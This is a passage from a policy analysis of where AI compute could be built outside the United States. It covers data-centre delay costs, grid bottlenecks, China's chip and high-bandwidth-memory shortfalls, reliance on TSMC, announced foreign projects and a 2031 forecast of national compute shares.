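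## Whether the capacity could be built in other countries

China has enough electricity to host far more AI compute but can't make enough chips. America's allies can buy the chips, but many need years to connect a large site to the grid. Even a determined effort probably couldn't bring the American share of world compute down to one half before 2030, and parity between the United States and China would depend on American chip exports.

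### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in each of ten countries. They compared its estimated revenue over a twelve-year life with the cost of equipment, construction, power, staff and taxes. They also estimated how long a project takes from approval until its first chips are running, by averaging the times for a site that waits for a grid connection and one that starts on its own gas generators.

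In the United States such a site is worth about $10 billion to its owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate how much of that value various setbacks would destroy:

| Setback for the American site | Loss |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Losing state tax breaks | $338 million |
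| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A company should therefore be willing to pay double for electricity if that gets its chips running a year sooner. The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million. The model is more useful for ranking the setbacks than for estimating what each would cost.

The United Arab Emirates, where officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI priority, is the fastest country at about 22 months. The United States takes 24 months, Britain 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. These figures leave out the search for land and the first planning permits. Single projects vary far more than the national figures. OpenAI powered up the first 147 MW at Abilene in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land.

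The ranking by value follows the ranking by speed quite closely. The Emirates come first, with a site worth 3.5 per cent more than the American one. The United States is second, Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth and Germany is last. Small changes in timing reorder the list:

| Change | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| American projects take a year longer | United States falls from second to fifth |
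| American projects finish nine months sooner | United States overtakes the Emirates |
| Indian projects finish a year sooner | India rises from fifth to second |
| War delays Emirati projects by 18 months | Emirates fall from first to fourth |
| A long war adds a year, higher building costs and insurance | Emirates fall to sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States |

The baseline ranking does not account for the war with Iran, although Iranian drones had hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf before the paper came out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance there rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. They think a short war would put the Emirates only slightly behind the United States.

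Sites in Finland, Canada and India are worth nearly as much as one in the United States. A year's delay would lower the American site's value by about 5.5 per cent and put it below all three, so none of them is further behind than that today. On these numbers, an American charge of about $600 million on each 100 MW site would make all three better places to build. Demand has a larger effect, since 5 per cent more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5 per cent. Owners would lose little by building in Finland instead of Texas, as long as the Finnish site opened on time.

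The timings are a bigger problem for a government that wants the American share to fall quickly. Two years of preparation abroad, followed by the 17 months of redirection calculated earlier, would last until spring 2030. If other countries needed three years to prepare and growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year by then, the American share wouldn't fall to half until early 2033.

### Grid connections

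Most of the delay comes from the electricity grid. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centres of all kinds will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites account for around 50 GW of projected capacity, about as much as Great Britain uses at its peak.

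Those 50 GW are three times the 16 GW of IT power that other countries would have to add to reduce today's American share to half, so the industry can build on that scale. There is also enough electricity if the sites are spread out. With cooling and other overhead, 16 GW running at full capacity would use about 180 terawatt-hours a year, which is nearly a quarter of what the Gulf states generated in 2023 but less than a tenth of India's output.

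Delivering the electricity is harder. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports the IEA's finding that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or new substation takes about twice as long. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the local system now supplies at peak, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's outlook.

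The countries that might take compute from the United States have some of the worst delays in getting power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of ten years or more to add power to the British grid, though the government has begun reforms. One important South Korean transmission line is eight years behind schedule. In India, a line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months, and disputes over land can add years. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks, take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five.

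Better rules would ease some of the grid constraints. Texas lets new power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are finished and cuts their output when lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. France has chosen four sites beside power stations where a data centre could connect almost at once. The IEA estimates that the grids of the United States and the EU could take another 110 GW of data centres if data centres cut their demand 1 per cent of the time. That would be more than enough for any of the ceilings, except that part of the added capacity would be in the United States.

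On-site gas generators can save a year or more, but they cost more to run and are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. A country that starts planning now would be behind American developers in the queue.

### Why China can't supply its own parity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and could power every AI chip it can plausibly make. Its computing capacity is limited by chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e because each chip is much faster.

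High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is currently the tightest limit. A processor can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so designers stack memory chips beside the processor and connect them to it with thousands of tiny wires. Three companies outside China dominated this business before CXMT, China's largest memory maker, began to produce HBM in quantity.

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls on it took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

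Huawei's 2026 output shows how short China is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of the chips, about 750,000, use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 use stockpiled HBM or stacks smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use other smuggled stacks. Only about 240,000 contain HBM made in China.

Epoch AI also calculates how much computing capacity Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM but get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times as large. Huawei's memory shortage eases over this period, but its processors fall further behind Nvidia's. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Nvidia's manufacturer can fit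 about twice as many transistors into the same area as Huawei's can.

Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Reaching parity by building in China would take 64 units, or 32 million H100e. At its 2028 rate, Huawei would need more than thirty years to make that many, even if the United States added nothing. Other Chinese designers might together add a third to a half of Huawei's output, based on the share of CXMT's memory that Epoch AI assumes they get.

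Huawei would still fall short under more favourable assumptions. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100e that year, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Chinese memory production expanded very fast, Huawei could make between 12 and 18 million H100e in 2030. At that rate it could supply today's 32 million in two or three years, but the American stock would have grown many times over by then.

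Parity in the next few years would therefore require the United States to send China chips totalling 32 million H100e or, if China imported none, to disable 64 of its own 74 units. The transfer would equal about 17 months of Nvidia's entire output at the 2026 rate.

American policy limits China's access to computing capacity. The 879,000 chips that Washington has licensed for China, counted as one H100e each, would supply less than 3 per cent of the 32 million H100e. The November 2026 rule restricts what Chinese companies can rent abroad, and older controls cover HBM and chipmaking equipment. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that American and Taiwanese controls also stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced chips for companies in mainland China.

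Some chips still get past these controls. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies that reached Huawei through shell companies after the rules took effect. Even with smuggling on that scale, Huawei's output has stayed at only a few per cent of Nvidia's. A parity agreement would require the United States to drop the central aim of its chip policy towards China, and China to trust that the shipments would continue.

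### One manufacturer in Taiwan

Spreading data centres across more countries would not reduce their dependence on TSMC. Clusters in Norway and Texas would both need TSMC's factories for new and replacement chips.

If a war or blockade stopped those factories, no country could quickly rebuild what it had lost in a seizure, and the distribution of compute at that point would last for years. This makes balanced siting more valuable, because opponents of a seizure can catch up by buying new chips only while Taiwan keeps producing them and will sell to them. Dependence on those factories also gives whoever controls Taiwan leverage over every other country, which no distribution of data centres can remove.

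### Projects outside the United States and China

Companies and governments have announced a great deal of capacity in other countries. Europe 2031 lists projects of a gigawatt or more that add up to almost 24 GW outside Europe, and its database of European sites reaches about 21 GW by 2031. Much less of this is running or has a firm date:

| Place | Announced | Signs of progress |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | Epoch AI's cluster database marks the campus as planned, for 2030 |
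| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 GW | First 300 MW at Neom due in 2028 |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 GW | 1 GW at Jamnagar due in 2027 |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 GW | No major AI site publicly known to be running in June 2026 |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 GW | Announcements only |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 GW | Announcements only |
| Europe | About 21 GW by 2031, with gigawatt sites in France and Portugal | About 2 GW likely to be running by the end of 2026 |

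The European Union's programme shows how slow construction can be to start. The EU has promised up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction had not begun on any of them, more than a year after the announcement. Even if all five opened with Nvidia B200s, their combined capacity would be about 1.3 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 has now.

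Construction abroad is also too slow to accommodate redirected chips. Cutting the American share to one half in 16 months would require other countries to house about 31 GW of redirected chips, in addition to the chips they would have received anyway. The announced projects would provide 45 GW over about five years if companies built all of them.

Counting planned clusters can make the future distribution of computing capacity look balanced. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up existing and planned clusters to 2030, using data to July 2025 and leaving out China. The United States has 54 per cent of that total, the EU 3 per cent and the rest of the world 43 per cent. If China held a tenth of world compute, the American share would be just under half.

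Most of that apparent balance probably comes from one planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The total for the rest of the world triples in 2030, and the campus, which the database lists at 20 million H100e, would account for about nine tenths of the increase. Without that entry, the American share of the plans outside China would be 73 per cent.

### The forecast for 2031

Europe 2031 projects that the United States will have a little under 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031 if policies stay as they are. It measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because China's chips are less efficient. The second column converts the shares to H100e, assuming that China's chips stay as far behind other chips as they are now.

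| 2031 | Share of power capacity | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 76% |
| China | 15% | 7% |
| Europe | 5% | 5% |
| All other countries | 11% | 12% |

The American share of computing capacity would not fall from today's 74 per cent if measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). It would fall a little if measured in gigawatts, but a seizure would still leave the United States with more than twice as much capacity as the rest of the world.

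To meet the ceiling of one half, other countries would need about 70 GW beyond their forecast capacity, roughly three times the 24 GW of gigawatt-scale projects outside Europe. To meet the ceiling of one third, they would need about 130 GW more.

The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of the announced European projects and that China's share will rise to 15 per cent, a figure taken from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. It assigns the rest of a world total of about 370 GW to the United States. The American share would then be about 255 GW, a fifth of the country's entire generating capacity today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States added only about 50 GW of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023.

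The IEA's figures imply a much smaller world total. O'Sullivan reports that the IEA expects about 120 GW of new data centre capacity by 2030, more than three quarters of it for AI. Together with existing capacity, that gives roughly 130 GW of AI capacity, growing about 1.3-fold a year. Bottlenecks have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

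A smaller total could change the shares a lot, depending on which countries' projects fail. If every foreign plan survived and China still had 15 per cent, the United States would have only about half of a 130 GW total. But the same shortages would affect projects abroad, many of which have made less progress than American ones. If all countries' plans shrank by the same proportion, the American share would stay near 70 per cent, and governments would have fewer new chips to redirect because growth would be slower.

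### Whether American shortages will push building abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States will run short of places to build. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said power is his company's biggest problem. Legislators have proposed bills to block new data centres even in Virginia, which already hosts many, and in lightly regulated states such as Georgia and Oklahoma. Finland, Canada and India would all become more attractive if these pressures added a year to American projects, and compute might then spread without any agreement.

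So far, though, the American share of new compute has been rising. Developers who meet resistance in one state can go to another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves doubt that the broadest attempts to block construction will succeed.

Developers are also making their own electricity. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects proposed or under active development for American data centres. If all were built, they could power more than the 31 GW of chips that redirection would have sent abroad. But satellite tracking reported in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* shows that many are still at an early stage, so they won't be built soon.

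A shortage must also be worse in the United States than elsewhere to send projects abroad. Late deliveries of transformers and turbines delay sites in Germany as well as in Ohio. Local opposition is more likely to send projects abroad, because a ban in Virginia doesn't slow construction in Canada.

The overflow might not go to the countries where it would most improve the balance. Companies would choose the countries that could connect them soonest, and the Emirates could do so first. American companies would probably run many of the new sites, which would make those sites less useful to their host countries after an American seizure.

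Even a severe shortage might not bring the United States' share of total compute down to one half. Suppose it halved the new compute that the United States could install, from 78 units in every 100 to 39. If the other 39 were never built, the United States would still install 64 per cent of new compute, and its share of the total would stay well above one half. If all 39 were installed abroad, it would install 39 per cent, and its share of the total could fall to one half in about 16 months. But other countries would then have to install 61 units instead of 22, nearly three times as many, while waiting for many of the same transformers and turbines.
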